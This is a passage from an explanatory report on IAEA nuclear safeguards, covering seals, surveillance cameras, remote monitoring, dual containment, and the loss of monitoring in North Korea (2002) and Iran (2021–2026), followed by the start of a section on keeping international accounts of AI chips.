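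Johnston also saw a flaw in the basic design of conventional seals, which must preserve evidence of tampering until an inspector returns. This gives an intruder time to hide the evidence. He proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which store a secret when someone closes them and erase it at once if they detect tampering. The intruder then has no evidence to hide and cannot restore the secret. Johnston's team had built nearly two dozen prototypes, so he was arguing partly for his own designs. EOSS applies a similar idea to its electronics. If anybody opens or drills into its housing, it deletes the keys it uses to authenticate its data. An emergency battery that lasts about ten years ensures it always has enough power to do this.

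### The IAEA's assessments and redesigns

The IAEA has an independent organisation look for weaknesses in every sealing system it authorises, and it does the same for its unattended monitors. By 2022 these vulnerability assessments formed part of the approval process for new equipment. An assessment made after the design is finished can lead to expensive changes. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (Brockman, Johnston and colleagues, 2010) describes an alternative in which assessors work with the designers from the earliest possible stage. Brockman and colleagues credit the idea to the General Physics Institute in Moscow, which suggested it in 1998, and acknowledge that it adds cost and delays deployment. The IAEA obtained an improved adhesive seal, VOID-3, this way, though it uses adhesive seals only for temporary jobs, normally of 24 hours or less.

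The IAEA also tried to improve the metal cap seal while keeping its 1960s design. In 2011 it was developing a laser scan of the metal surface to detect counterfeits, which would let a machine identify each seal with fewer errors than a person comparing images. It also planned to use an electrical probe to find breaks in the wire.

Replacing the metal cap seal took time, and the planned expansion in 2023 came 21 years after the 2002 report from Los Alamos. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* notes that the metal cap had become part of the culture of safeguards, and that the IAEA had to balance security against cost and ease of use. A seal that resisted every attack but took ten minutes to fit would expose inspectors to more radiation and leave them less time for measurements. Any replacement also had to be acceptable to other inspectorates that might share it.

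### How often to take a picture

The IAEA used no cameras for surveillance in its first decade. By early 1976 it had about 60 optical systems, most of them commercial film cameras it had adapted. Its standard system by 1978 was a pair of Minolta home-movie cameras. Some inspectors had to develop the film in their hotel bath or sink until a dry process made this unnecessary.

The main setting on such a camera is the interval between pictures. The IAEA wants at least two pictures of any item that moves, because one would show that the item was there but not which way it was going. If the fastest way to move a cask out of view takes 30 minutes, the camera has to take a picture at least every 15 minutes to photograph it twice.

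Early cameras could not always meet this requirement because they ran out of film. Suppose a camera has to cover 90 days between visits. The number of pictures it can store then determines the shortest interval it can use:

| System | Pictures stored | Interval over 90 days | Shortest movement certain to appear twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Minolta film camera | 3,600 | 36 minutes | 72 minutes |
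| Later Minolta film camera | 7,200 | 18 minutes | 36 minutes |
| First IAEA video system | 180,000 | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Digital camera with 2-gigabyte card | up to 150,000 | 52 seconds | 104 seconds |

Film cameras could therefore monitor a pond where moving a heavy cask takes hours, but not a store where someone could remove a small container in a few minutes. Some Minolta cameras could take pictures at random intervals, which made it harder to time a movement between pictures.

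Video removed most of this limit but brought other problems. The first system, from an Austrian company, recorded on open reels and needed a lot of maintenance. A Canadian video-disc system needed so much maintenance that its users eventually replaced it. In the late 1980s the IAEA still had about 200 twin Minolta systems to replace, and it began routine use of a modular US video system in 1991. The new pictures were in black and white, whereas film had been in colour.

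More pictures also take longer to review. An inspector viewing one picture per second would need 50 hours to get through 180,000. Software can shorten this by selecting only the pictures in which something has changed. Richter reports reductions by a factor of up to 20, which would cut the 50 hours to as little as two and a half.

The saving depends on how busy the area is. An early scanner, from about 1981, copied each changed scene from film onto a video disc. It worked well where almost nothing happened, but in active areas the disc often filled up and the review stopped. Later software could select scenes either in the camera, to save storage and transmission, or during review. The IAEA considers cameras most effective in storage areas, where few ordinary activities look like the removal of material.

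### From a picture to evidence

An inspector can trust a picture only if nobody has altered it since the camera took it. Digital cameras therefore add a signature, a code calculated from the picture with a secret key. If someone changes the picture, the signature no longer matches. The IAEA's newest cameras use public-key cryptography, in which the signature is made with the secret key and checked with a different, public key. The IAEA can therefore let another inspectorate check the pictures without enabling it to forge them.

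Encryption keeps outsiders from seeing the pictures, which may reveal a plant's layout or commercial secrets. An encrypted picture can still be forged, so the IAEA also authenticates the pictures.

The equipment has to protect the secret key and the sensor, since an intruder who controlled them could sign false pictures. The Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS), which the IAEA began to introduce in 2012, keeps all the sensitive parts in a sealed core module inside the camera, and any attempt to open the module should leave evidence. Because the camera signs and stores its data in this module, the IAEA does not have to trust the cables, computers and network outside it. The pictures remain in the camera if this outside equipment fails, and the signature check fails if someone tampers with the data on the way. Commercial contractors can therefore repair the outside equipment.

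Radiation detectors are harder to protect in this way because they usually must be placed some distance from their electronics, so the IAEA has to protect the detector, the signal cable and the electronics separately.

NGSS replaced cameras built around an earlier digital module, the DCM 14. An NGSS camera takes up to one colour picture a second, which would add up to nearly 7.8 million over 90 days of continuous use at that rate. It can record up to four fields of view at once, so in some places one camera can replace several older ones.

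A valid signature shows that a picture came from a particular camera, but not that the camera had a clear view. The IAEA therefore developed a battery-powered backup lamp. In 2011 it was also developing a laser rangefinder for the older cameras, to guard against tampering in front of the lens.

Equipment can also stop working. Cameras and other instruments produce state-of-health data, such as reports of a fault, low power or a possible attempt to open the housing. If inspectors collect this data only every three months, a camera that fails the day after a visit could leave the store unmonitored for almost three months. With remote transmission, the IAEA can learn of the failure within a day or so, which shortens the gap.

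The United States had developed a system called RECOVER to monitor such equipment over ordinary telephone lines, and worldwide tests showed that the idea could work. The IAEA began routine remote monitoring in 1997. By 2010 it had connected 140 surveillance systems and 93 radiation monitors to its headquarters, which collected their state-of-health data every night. At about the same time it had roughly 400 surveillance systems with 1,000 cameras at 170 sites, so about a third of the systems were sending data to Vienna.

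Remote monitoring is cheap to run. In 2011 the IAEA likened the typical monthly communication costs to those of a home internet connection. But the savings depend on how many visits it replaces, so the IAEA decided to do a cost–benefit analysis before each installation. It thought the equipment might not be worthwhile at light-water reactors in states with an additional protocol, because inspectors already visited those sites less often.

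Operators have their own concerns about remote access. The IAEA may want it to update software or fix faults in its equipment, but any such connection creates some risk of unauthorised entry. An operator that agreed to the equipment only on condition that it sends pictures after a delay will also want assurance that nobody at the IAEA can change that setting remotely.

By the mid-2010s the IAEA had more than 1,400 cameras, along with 400 radiation and other sensors. It maintained about as many cameras in 2025.

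### What other instruments add to a picture

The IAEA acknowledged in the 1970s that cameras can rarely show how much nuclear material is inside a cask. To find out what is moving, it needs instruments that respond to the material.

One solution is to place radiation detectors along the fuel's route. At reactors that use plutonium fuel, for example, unattended monitors measure neutrons and gamma rays as an assembly passes. Together, the readings from successive points distinguish fresh fuel from spent fuel or other irradiated material. A nearby camera can show which machine was carrying the assembly. The detectors can also trigger the camera, so it stores pictures only when radioactive material is present.

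Some unattended instruments measure precisely enough to support the accounts. In one system for mixed uranium and plutonium oxides, an inspector gives the operator a list of canisters, and plant staff put them through a counter during their normal shifts. A camera records each canister's number. An improved version of the system has an uncertainty below 0.85% for canisters containing 5 to 16 kg of plutonium, so inspectors can send fewer samples to a laboratory. At some enrichment plants, a monitor on the product pipes checks that the gas is still low-enriched uranium and sends its status to the IAEA twice a day.

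All this equipment has to work unattended. Before installing an unattended system, the IAEA runs it at headquarters on simulated signals for at least 90 days, the usual time between visits. The system must complete a full inspection period without a failure. The IAEA expects the test to expose faulty components and configuration errors while technicians can still reach them easily.

#### Reactors that refuel while running

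Most power reactors shut down for several weeks to refuel, so the IAEA can plan its surveillance around the shutdown. Canadian-designed CANDU reactors discharge small bundles of fuel while operating, and inspectors would have to be there all year to see every one. The IAEA therefore monitors the fuel's route out of the reactor with separate instruments. One detects irradiated fuel as it leaves the core, and another counts the bundles on their way to the storage pond and records their direction. A third checks whether any irradiated fuel has left through openings outside the normal route.

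Around 1981–82, gaps in surveillance at Pakistan's Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP), a Canadian-supplied reactor of this kind, left the IAEA unable to give assurance that no fuel had been diverted. Canada had stopped supplying fuel in 1976 and Pakistan had since begun to make its own, so the IAEA could no longer check the number of bundles against a foreign supplier's shipping records.

Counting the bundles in the pond would not have revealed whether the operator had put undeclared bundles through the reactor and removed them during a gap in surveillance, since every declared bundle could still have been in its place. Only a continuous record of what entered and left the core could have ruled this out. The IAEA did not conclude in its statement that Pakistan had done this, but the statement meant that the agency could not exclude the possibility.

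Pakistan later accepted additional surveillance at the plant, for which suitable instruments already existed. Sandia National Laboratories had developed a bundle counter that went into a CANDU reactor in 1975 and, according to Richter, operated for years without failure.

#### Reactor power and laser curtains

A camera may not reveal undeclared uranium targets in a research reactor, since staff put samples in and take them out as part of their normal work. Running the reactor harder or longer than declared would, however, produce more heat. The IAEA can measure this with a power monitor on the cooling circuit:

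Power = flow of water × heat capacity of water × rise in temperature

If 100 kg of water a second passes through the reactor and warms by 12°C, the power is about 100 × 4.2 × 12 = 5,040 kilowatts, or 5 megawatts. An operator that had declared 4 megawatts would have to explain the difference. The monitor also adds up the energy produced over time, and analysts can use the total to judge whether the reactor could have made a substantial amount of plutonium. This method does not depend on radiation levels, which change whenever the operator rearranges the core. But it gives only an upper limit on how much plutonium the reactor could have made, and a state that kept to the declared power could still use some of the neutrons to irradiate undeclared targets.

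For spent-fuel ponds, the IAEA worked on a laser curtain called LASSY. A laser sweeps a thin layer just above the water, and any object lifted out has to pass through it. The curtain would register brief movements that a camera taking a picture every few minutes could miss, and it would need no lighting. It could not tell a fuel assembly from a tool, so inspectors would still need a picture or a radiation reading to identify the object. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later developed an improved version.

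The IAEA has also begun to compare data from different instruments automatically, using what it calls a near real time system. The operator declares an action, such as loading a canister with spent fuel, and the system checks the declaration against records from the equipment on site. If they match, the system can notify the operator to proceed to the next step, such as welding the canister shut for long-term storage.

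## How the measures cover one another, and what happens when one is lost

The IAEA compares data from different instruments because no single instrument can show both what a container holds and where it has been. It therefore works out how a state might cheat at each site, and chooses measures so that one would give early warning and another could confirm or dispel the suspicion.

### Warning and confirmation

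| Way of cheating | What should notice it | How soon | What settles the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow removal from a bulk process | Trend in material unaccounted for (MUF); monitors on tanks and pipes | Months or years; at a large plant, possibly never | Cleaning out the equipment and measuring everything |
| Abrupt removal of a significant quantity | Camera, seal or radiation monitor in a store; near-real-time balance in a process | About a day with remote data, otherwise at the next balance or visit | Counting and re-measuring the stock |
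| Dummy items | Radiation measurement of a random sample | The first inspection that selects a dummy | More precise measurement of the suspect item |
| False records | Comparison of shippers' and receivers' reports; inspectors' audit | One to two months for a mismatch between reports | Inspectors' own measurements, with the source documents |
| Tampering with a seal | Examination of the seal; log of an active seal | Within a day or so if the seal reports remotely, otherwise after the next visit | Re-measuring what the seal protected |

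A new measurement settles every case in the table. Seals, cameras and accounts mostly show the IAEA where it needs to measure and how urgently. This fits the 1971 ranking, which put material accountancy first. But the accounts are too slow to work alone, because a state has until 30 days after the end of the month in which its stock changes to report the change. A transfer on the first of the month may therefore not appear in the IAEA's records for about two months, twice the timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium (HEU). Inspections, seals and cameras have to cover the time before the reports arrive.

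Coverage is weakest in the table's first row, because seals and cameras are of limited use where material is supposed to move. The IAEA cannot seal a pipe that carries plutonium solution all day. It can watch the exits from the process area and compare the levels in successive tanks, but at a large plant a thief who took small amounts over a long time could keep the loss within the measurement error, as the arithmetic for Rokkasho showed.

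In the other rows, a state would usually have to combine several kinds of cheating. To steal a container from a store, for example, it might have to avoid the camera, replace the seal, leave a dummy container and leave its books unchanged. Suppose the state has a 30% chance of getting past the camera, a 30% chance that its forged seal passes inspection and a 50% chance that inspectors do not select the dummy for measurement. If these chances are independent, the theft has a 4.5% chance of going undetected (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5), even though no single measure has more than a 70% chance of detecting it.

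These figures are invented, and the IAEA has no reliable ones for its own seals and cameras. The chances may not be independent either, because a plant manager who knows when a camera is due for repair and which seals inspectors checked last time could plan around several measures at once.

### When a seal is broken or a camera fails

In IAEA usage, an anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from diversion, or one that prevents the IAEA from concluding that no diversion took place. The second half of the definition covers many ordinary accidents, such as a forklift hitting a seal or a lamp burning out. If accidents damaged only one seal in a thousand, inspectors would have found about 24 damaged seals among the 24,000 they verified in 2025, even if there had been no theft. An inspectorate that treated each damaged seal as proof of removal would soon lose the cooperation of operators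 and the attention of governments.

Inspectors therefore start with the explanations that are easiest to check. They ask the operator what happened, read the equipment's fault log, and check whether another instrument covered the same place at the same time. Camera footage may show, for example, a worker cutting a seal while firefighters wait behind him. If doubt remains, inspectors measure the material again. If the result matches the last verified figure, they attach new seals and use the new measurement as the baseline. Otherwise, the IAEA has found a discrepancy in the material itself, which is much stronger evidence of diversion than a cut seal.

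How much inspectors have to re-measure depends on how the seals and cameras were arranged. In the earlier example of a store with 400 containers of plutonium oxide, suppose every container has its own seal and a camera covers the room. If one seal is broken, inspectors have to measure only that container. If the camera fails but all the seals are intact, they may need to measure only their usual sample. But if the IAEA had saved money by sealing only the door, and both that seal and the camera failed, inspectors would have to treat all 400 containers as unverified. They would then need to measure 176 containers to have a 90% chance of detecting the theft of four.

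Re-measurement establishes what is in the store now, but it may not reveal what happened during the gap, which was a problem at Pakistan's Karachi reactor. A state could also have borrowed material to refill the containers before inspectors returned, so inspectors may have to check other sites that hold the same kind of material. Re-measurement also requires access to the material, which inspectors do not always have even when everyone cooperates.

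### Spent fuel in dry casks

Inspectors can check spent fuel in a pond fairly easily by standing on the bridge above the water, counting the assemblies and pointing a viewing device at each one. After some years the operator may move the fuel into dry casks to make room in the pond. These are thick-walled, air-cooled containers, and nobody can see the fuel once it is inside.

Suppose a cask holds 20 assemblies with half a tonne of fuel each. If about 1% of the fuel is plutonium, as in the spent fuel sent to Rokkasho, the cask contains about 100 kg of plutonium, or more than twelve significant quantities. To look inside, the operator would have to return the cask to a pond, fill the cask with water and unbolt the lid, or cut it open if it is welded. This would expose workers to some radiation, and an old power station may no longer have a pond. Measuring from outside is difficult because the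 walls block radiation and the outer assemblies shield the inner ones.

The IAEA therefore makes its best measurement before loading. Inspectors check the assemblies for missing pins as well as for complete dummies. The IAEA then watches each assembly into the cask, in person or by camera, and keeps watching until the lid is on and sealed. It needs an unbroken record because, if someone swapped an assembly between the measurement and the closing of the lid, the accounts would list the replacement as real fuel for decades.

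Once the cask is closed, the IAEA applies dual containment and surveillance, or dual C/S. Two devices have to cover every plausible way of removing the fuel, and no single fault or method of tampering should defeat both. The pair might be a seal and a camera, or two seals that work on different principles, such as a metal cap and a fibre-optic loop. Two metal caps would not qualify, because someone who could forge one could forge the other. If one device gives no clear result but the other shows that nobody opened the cask, the IAEA can normally still accept the earlier measurement.

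Suppose a store has 100 casks, and each device has a 5% chance of giving an unclear result in any year. With one device per cask, the IAEA would have to find a way to re-verify an average of five casks a year. With two independent devices per cask, both would fail for a given cask 0.25% of the time, and the average would fall to one cask every four years. A fire or flood could make both devices fail together. If there were a 1% chance each year of an event that destroyed every seal and camera in the hall, such events would add an average of only one cask a year, but the IAEA would have to re-verify all 100 at once.

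Dual C/S makes it practical to inspect spent fuel in long-term storage. The timeliness goal for the plutonium in the fuel is three months, and no operator could open 100 casks four times a year. Inspectors can instead check seals and review pictures, which takes much less time and exposes them to little radiation.

The drawback is that the IAEA then depends on a measurement it cannot repeat. Every later conclusion about a cask relies on the measurement made when it was loaded and on every change of equipment since. Batteries run down and seal types become obsolete, so over 40 or 50 years the IAEA will have to replace all the devices, perhaps several times. It must do so one device at a time, so that another still covers the cask during each change. The approach also assumes that the state will not interfere with the devices, or will at least let inspectors back in if it does.

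### North Korea, 1994–2002

North Korea accepted such devices for eight years. The dispute over its first plutonium declaration had ended unresolved in 1994. In May and June of that year, it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its 5-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon without letting the IAEA set aside selected rods for measurement. Measuring those rods and knowing their positions in the core could have shown how long the fuel had been in the reactor, and so whether the operator had secretly replaced an earlier load. Once workers had mixed up the rods, no seal or later inspection could recover that information.

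On 21 October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze the reactor, its reprocessing plant, its fuel fabrication plant and the construction of two larger reactors. In return it would receive two light-water reactors, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first of them was ready. The UN Security Council asked the IAEA to monitor the freeze. The IAEA sealed equipment, installed cameras and kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously. An American team packed the 8,000 rods into steel canisters in the pond, and the IAEA sealed the canisters.

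Monitoring a freeze is simpler than safeguarding a working plant. The reprocessing line was not running, so nobody had to calculate MUF for it, and there were no ordinary operations that could hide a theft. Opening a valve or lifting a canister would have been a violation in itself. Seals and cameras were well suited to this task, and for eight years they supported the conclusion that the rods were still in the pond and the plants were idle.

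The IAEA had continuity of knowledge about where the fuel was, but it never had a good measurement of the plutonium in the rods to preserve, because North Korea refused to let it take one. Outside experts could only estimate the amount, usually at 25 to 30 kg, or more than three significant quantities. North Korea also kept inspectors away from the evidence that might have settled the older dispute.

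The devices also covered only the places named in the freeze. In October 2002, US officials said that North Korea had admitted to a separate programme to enrich uranium. North Korea disputed their account, but in 2010 it showed a visiting American group an enrichment plant at Yongbyon. As in Iraq, effective monitoring of the known route to a weapon provided no information about the other route.

The arrangement collapsed within weeks. In November 2002 the consortium supplying the oil suspended deliveries. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart its plants and asked the IAEA to remove its equipment. From about 21 December North Korean staff cut the seals and disabled the cameras. They started with the reactor and moved on to the pond, the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant over the next few days. The IAEA had inspectors on the site, so it could report each step almost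 at once. On 27 December North Korea ordered the inspectors to leave, and they had gone by the end of the year.

This was about as early a warning as any safeguards system could give. On 6 January 2003 the Board of Governors demanded that North Korea restore the monitoring. Four days later North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed it needed only one more day, since it had suspended an earlier withdrawal in 1993 the day before it was due to take effect. On 12 February the Board reported the matter to the Security Council, which passed no resolution on North Korea's programme until 2006.

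North Korea restarted the reactor in February 2003 and said that it had finished reprocessing the 8,000 rods by the end of June. American visitors saw the empty pond in January 2004, and North Korea tested its first nuclear explosive in October 2006. By North Korea's account, governments had about six months between the cutting of the seals and the end of reprocessing. The safeguards had met their purpose of timely detection. They probably also made the political consequences of breaking the freeze more serious, since North Korea had to do it openly, but the seals and cameras could not stop North Korea once it accepted those consequences.

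### Iran's loss of monitoring in stages, 2021–2025

The IAEA lost its knowledge more gradually in Iran, and it lost track of the centrifuges years before it lost track of the uranium. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on enrichment and much more monitoring than its basic safeguards agreement required, in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring. It also stopped applying the additional protocol and the rule that it must provide design information as soon as it decides to build a plant.

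For a time, the IAEA's cameras stayed in the workshops that made centrifuge parts, but Iran kept the recordings and promised to hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions. The IAEA could then have reviewed them and filled the gap in its knowledge. The two sides did not restore the nuclear deal, and Iran did not hand over the recordings. In June 2022, after the IAEA's Board criticised Iran over unexplained traces of uranium at undeclared places, Iran removed 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment installed under the deal. Grossi, the Director General, warned that within three to four weeks the IAEA would be unable to restore continuity of knowledge about the activities this equipment had monitored.

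The basic agreement remained in force, and about 40 other cameras stayed in place. Inspectors still verified the uranium and visited the enrichment plants, which is how they found the changed pipework at Fordow in 2023. Before the attacks of June 2025, they were inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). By then the IAEA had a close estimate of Iran's enriched uranium but not of how many centrifuges Iran had built to enrich it further. Without the additional protocol, it also had few ways to look for an undeclared plant where those centrifuges might be running.

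On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to examine it the next day, but Israel began attacking Iran that morning. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on the eve of the war, nearly all of it as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. This included the 440.9 kg enriched up to 60% and another 184.1 kg enriched up to 20%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material but had not yet checked the other 8 kg, which the agency estimated using information from Iran and the plants' past operating records.

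### Iran since the attacks

The attacks affected seven declared facilities that contained nuclear material. Thirteen others, including the Bushehr power plant, were undamaged, and inspectors returned to some of these first. On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for all the sites. Iran undertook to report on the damaged facilities and their uranium as soon as possible. In November the IAEA recorded that Iran had allowed 11 inspections by the 11th, all at undamaged sites, but had not reported on the damaged ones.

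The Cairo agreement lasted ten weeks. On 20 November the Board asked the IAEA to report regularly on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the agreement terminated the same day. In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that no nuclear material had been diverted. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA once more stopped its work in Iran. Inspectors have since returned only to Bushehr, which runs on low-enriched fuel from Russia and has little bearing on the missing HEU.

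Satellite images can fill only a small part of the gap. In early February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images could not show what the vehicles carried, if anything. Iran might have been moving the uranium, repairing the tunnels or protecting them against another attack. The IAEA treated the traffic as a reason to inspect, as it would a broken seal, and asked for access but did not get it.

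The uranium may well be where it was, but the IAEA has not verified this. Grossi said in March that the IAEA believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched material was in those tunnels, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In June he said the "widespread impression" was that the stock had not moved. The IAEA told governments in June 2026 that it could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium.

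On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China can veto any action by the Council, so a response was unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). After a similar referral in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain activities and later imposed sanctions.

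The IAEA's next report, circulated on 13 November, described no improvement. In particular, more than a year after Iran declared the new plant at Isfahan, the IAEA still did not know its exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Inspectors had also gone seventeen months without access to the HEU, against a goal of one month. Grossi proposed "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return in steps.

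At the Board meeting the following week, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The day before, Russia, China and Iran had said in a joint statement that inspections could fully resume only once hostilities and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against further attacks (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026).

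#### Iran's reasons

Iran has given several reasons for refusing access. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed sites was materially impossible. That month President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

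By November Iran was emphasising the threat of new attacks, and it told the IAEA that talks on restarting inspections could not resume while the US president was publicly threatening its nuclear facilities, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). Iran also objected to a US offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, saying the offer could draw inspectors into spying. Grossi promised to protect confidential information. Iran still expressed a "firm commitment" to full safeguards once conditions allowed.

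The IAEA holds that a safeguards agreement stays in force and that a state cannot legally suspend it under any circumstances. It has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and it offered early on to adapt its procedures to Iran's security concerns.

Iran's argument about physical danger is strongest at the bombed sites, where inspectors might face collapsed tunnels and leaking cylinders, but it does not explain why Iran has excluded them from most of the undamaged sites. Nor does it explain the missing written report, because Iran could record what was in the tunnels, and whether it has since been moved, without entering them. Iran's concern about secrecy is more relevant to the report, which would have to include the location of the HEU, and Iran's enemies could use that for targeting. The IAEA's restricted report of 13 November reached news agencies on the day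 it was circulated, although a state's accounting data receive much tighter protection than a report to the Board. The risk of a leak is a serious practical difficulty, but the agreement has no exception for it.

#### Unable to verify is not the same as diverted

The November report stated that the IAEA "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". The IAEA lacks the evidence to rule diversion out, but it has not announced that any of the 440.9 kg has gone to a weapons programme, and nothing it has published about the stock since the attacks would establish that.

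The Board has used the same kind of wording in different situations. It used it about North Korea in 1993, after samples had contradicted the country's declaration, and about Iran on 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks, when inspectors still had access to the declared stock. In Iran's case, the reason was undeclared material and activities at other locations, which Iran had failed to explain since 2019, and the Board found Iran in non-compliance over that failure. The issue remains unresolved and gives governments a reason to be suspicious of Iran, but it is not evidence about where the 60% uranium went after June 2025.

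A gap in the evidence is still serious when the amount of material is large. The stock contains about ten significant quantities, so even if the IAEA were nearly certain where 90% of it was, it might be unable to rule out the diversion of enough for one weapon. The longer the gap lasts, the more a state could have done with the material. For this reason the safeguards agreement lets the Board act when the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion has occurred. If the Board had to wait for proof of diversion, a state could prevent it from acting by keeping inspectors out.

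### Rebuilding a lost baseline

If inspectors return, they will have to start with a new declaration from Iran. Under Article 68 of its agreement, Iran must send a special report without delay when an unusual event may have caused a loss of nuclear material, or when damage to containment has made unauthorised removal possible. The bombing meets this test. The report would list the uranium at each affected site, its enrichment and its chemical form. Iran would also have to update the design information, since the IAEA's drawings show buildings that may no longer exist.

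The two sides would then agree on how to check the report. Inspectors could look for the old seals on surviving cylinders and compare the numbers and weights with their last records. If a seal is intact and the cylinder is undamaged, the earlier measurement might still be valid. Inspectors would have to weigh any other surviving cylinder, measure the enrichment from its gamma rays and send samples to the laboratory. Where cylinders are missing, they would also look for particles and signs of disturbance.

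Damaged cylinders would be harder to account for. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air, so a leak leaves uranium compounds on floors and rubble, and nobody can collect all of them. About 9.5% of the 440.9 kg is a significant quantity, so if a tenth of the uranium really was lost in the bombing, the accounts would look much the same as if someone had stolen enough for a bomb. Inspectors would have to judge from the wreckage whether the loss was plausible, and different governments might draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

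Even if the IAEA found all of the HEU, it would also have to account for the nearly 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium hexafluoride that Iran had, which Iran could have enriched further during the gap if it had a working plant. The IAEA says it would re-establish the state of the inventories from Iran's reports and its own verification, so neither is sufficient alone.

The missing years of centrifuge production may be impossible to reconstruct fully. Inspectors can measure uranium again whenever they find it, but no measurement of a workshop shows how many rotors it made in 2022 or where they went. The IAEA would have to estimate production from Iranian production records, raw material purchases and staff interviews, and then count whatever machines Iran presented. A machine in an undeclared building would be counted only if Iran chose to include it or other evidence led inspectors to it.

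### What all the measures depend on

Dual C/S guards against the failure of a single device, but the host state can disable all the devices at once by refusing to cooperate. The cameras are in its buildings and run on its electricity, and inspectors need its visas and escorts. In 2002 North Korea took only about ten days to remove every source of information the IAEA had on the site. The IAEA has lost access to the uranium that matters most in Iran, even though Iran has not left the NPT or formally ended its safeguards agreement. Satellite images do not require the state's permission, so they are valuable in such cases, but they cannot measure uranium stored underground.

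The measures also all start from the state's declarations. The IAEA needs a stock list to choose a sample of items to check, and design information to decide where to put a camera. At Isfahan it has only an announcement that a plant exists, so it cannot set up even the first material balance. Environmental samples and satellite images can expose a false or missing declaration, as in North Korea in 1992, but the IAEA then needs a corrected declaration before it can resume ordinary accounting.

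The IAEA's budget also limits every measure, including those meant to make up for the others. If the agency cannot afford a second camera or a quick repair, it may later need many more days of measurement, paid for from the same limited funds. The IAEA (2025) estimated the yearly cost of verifying the nuclear deal and the additional protocol in Iran at €10.4 million. It depended on voluntary contributions for €4.6 million (44%) of this, and at the end of August 2025 donors had pledged enough to cover the work on the deal only until the end of January 2026.

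## Keeping accounts of AI chips

Accounts of AI chips would depend on declarations in the same way. An owner would list its chips, and inspectors would compare the list with the machines in the data centre. The lists would form a chip registry, which would record each chip's unique identifier, owner and location. No international body runs one yet, but researchers have worked out much of the design, largely by adapting nuclear methods.

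### The books of one data centre

The natural balance area for chips is the data centre. The chipmaker would open an entry for each chip at the factory, under an identifier built into the chip. Many chips already have a burned-in serial number that an inspector can read on the hardware and electronically, as Shavit notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each owner would then report when a chip arrives, leaves, fails or is scrapped.

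Suppose a data centre starts a quarter with 100,000 chips, receives 4,000, sends 1,500 to another site and scraps 110 that have failed. Its books should then show 102,390 chips. Staff count the chips, and inspectors check the count.

Keeping accounts of AI chips is much easier than closing a material balance at a reprocessing plant. Chips are countable items, like fuel assemblies, so there is no measurement error. At a plant the size of Rokkasho, normal measurement error can hide ten significant quantities of plutonium, whereas even one missing chip leaves a visible gap in the accounts. Nobody can take 1% of each chip either, so inspectors need only check that the right chip is there, without the precise instruments that the IAEA uses to find small shortfalls.

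Other parts of accounting for chips are harder. Plutonium emits neutrons and gamma rays that inspectors can detect through a container wall, but a chip in a box gives off nothing distinctive. To tell a working chip from a replica, inspectors would have to open the server, or switch the chip on and check its identity. Chips also leave no traces like the uranium particles that IAEA inspectors collect on cloths, so inspectors would find little evidence of what an empty hall used to hold.

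Chips are also replaced often, while much of the nuclear material under IAEA safeguards stays in the same place for years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia processors at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, or more than one a day. An operator could report working chips as failed and sell them or move them elsewhere, so inspectors would need to check scrapped chips as well as installed ones. Owners also replace whole generations of chips as faster ones come out. The research institute Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. A chip registry would therefore have to handle a constant flow of deliveries, transfers and disposals.

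Even perfect accounts of where chips are would not show how they are used. A chip can be in its declared place and still be training a forbidden model, just as a declared reactor can be misused. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest a second set of accounts, in which the declared computing jobs at a site have to add up to the total its chips could have done. Inspectors would estimate that total from instruments such as power meters, so these accounts would have measurement error, which a chip count does not.

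### From Baker's design to the current proposals

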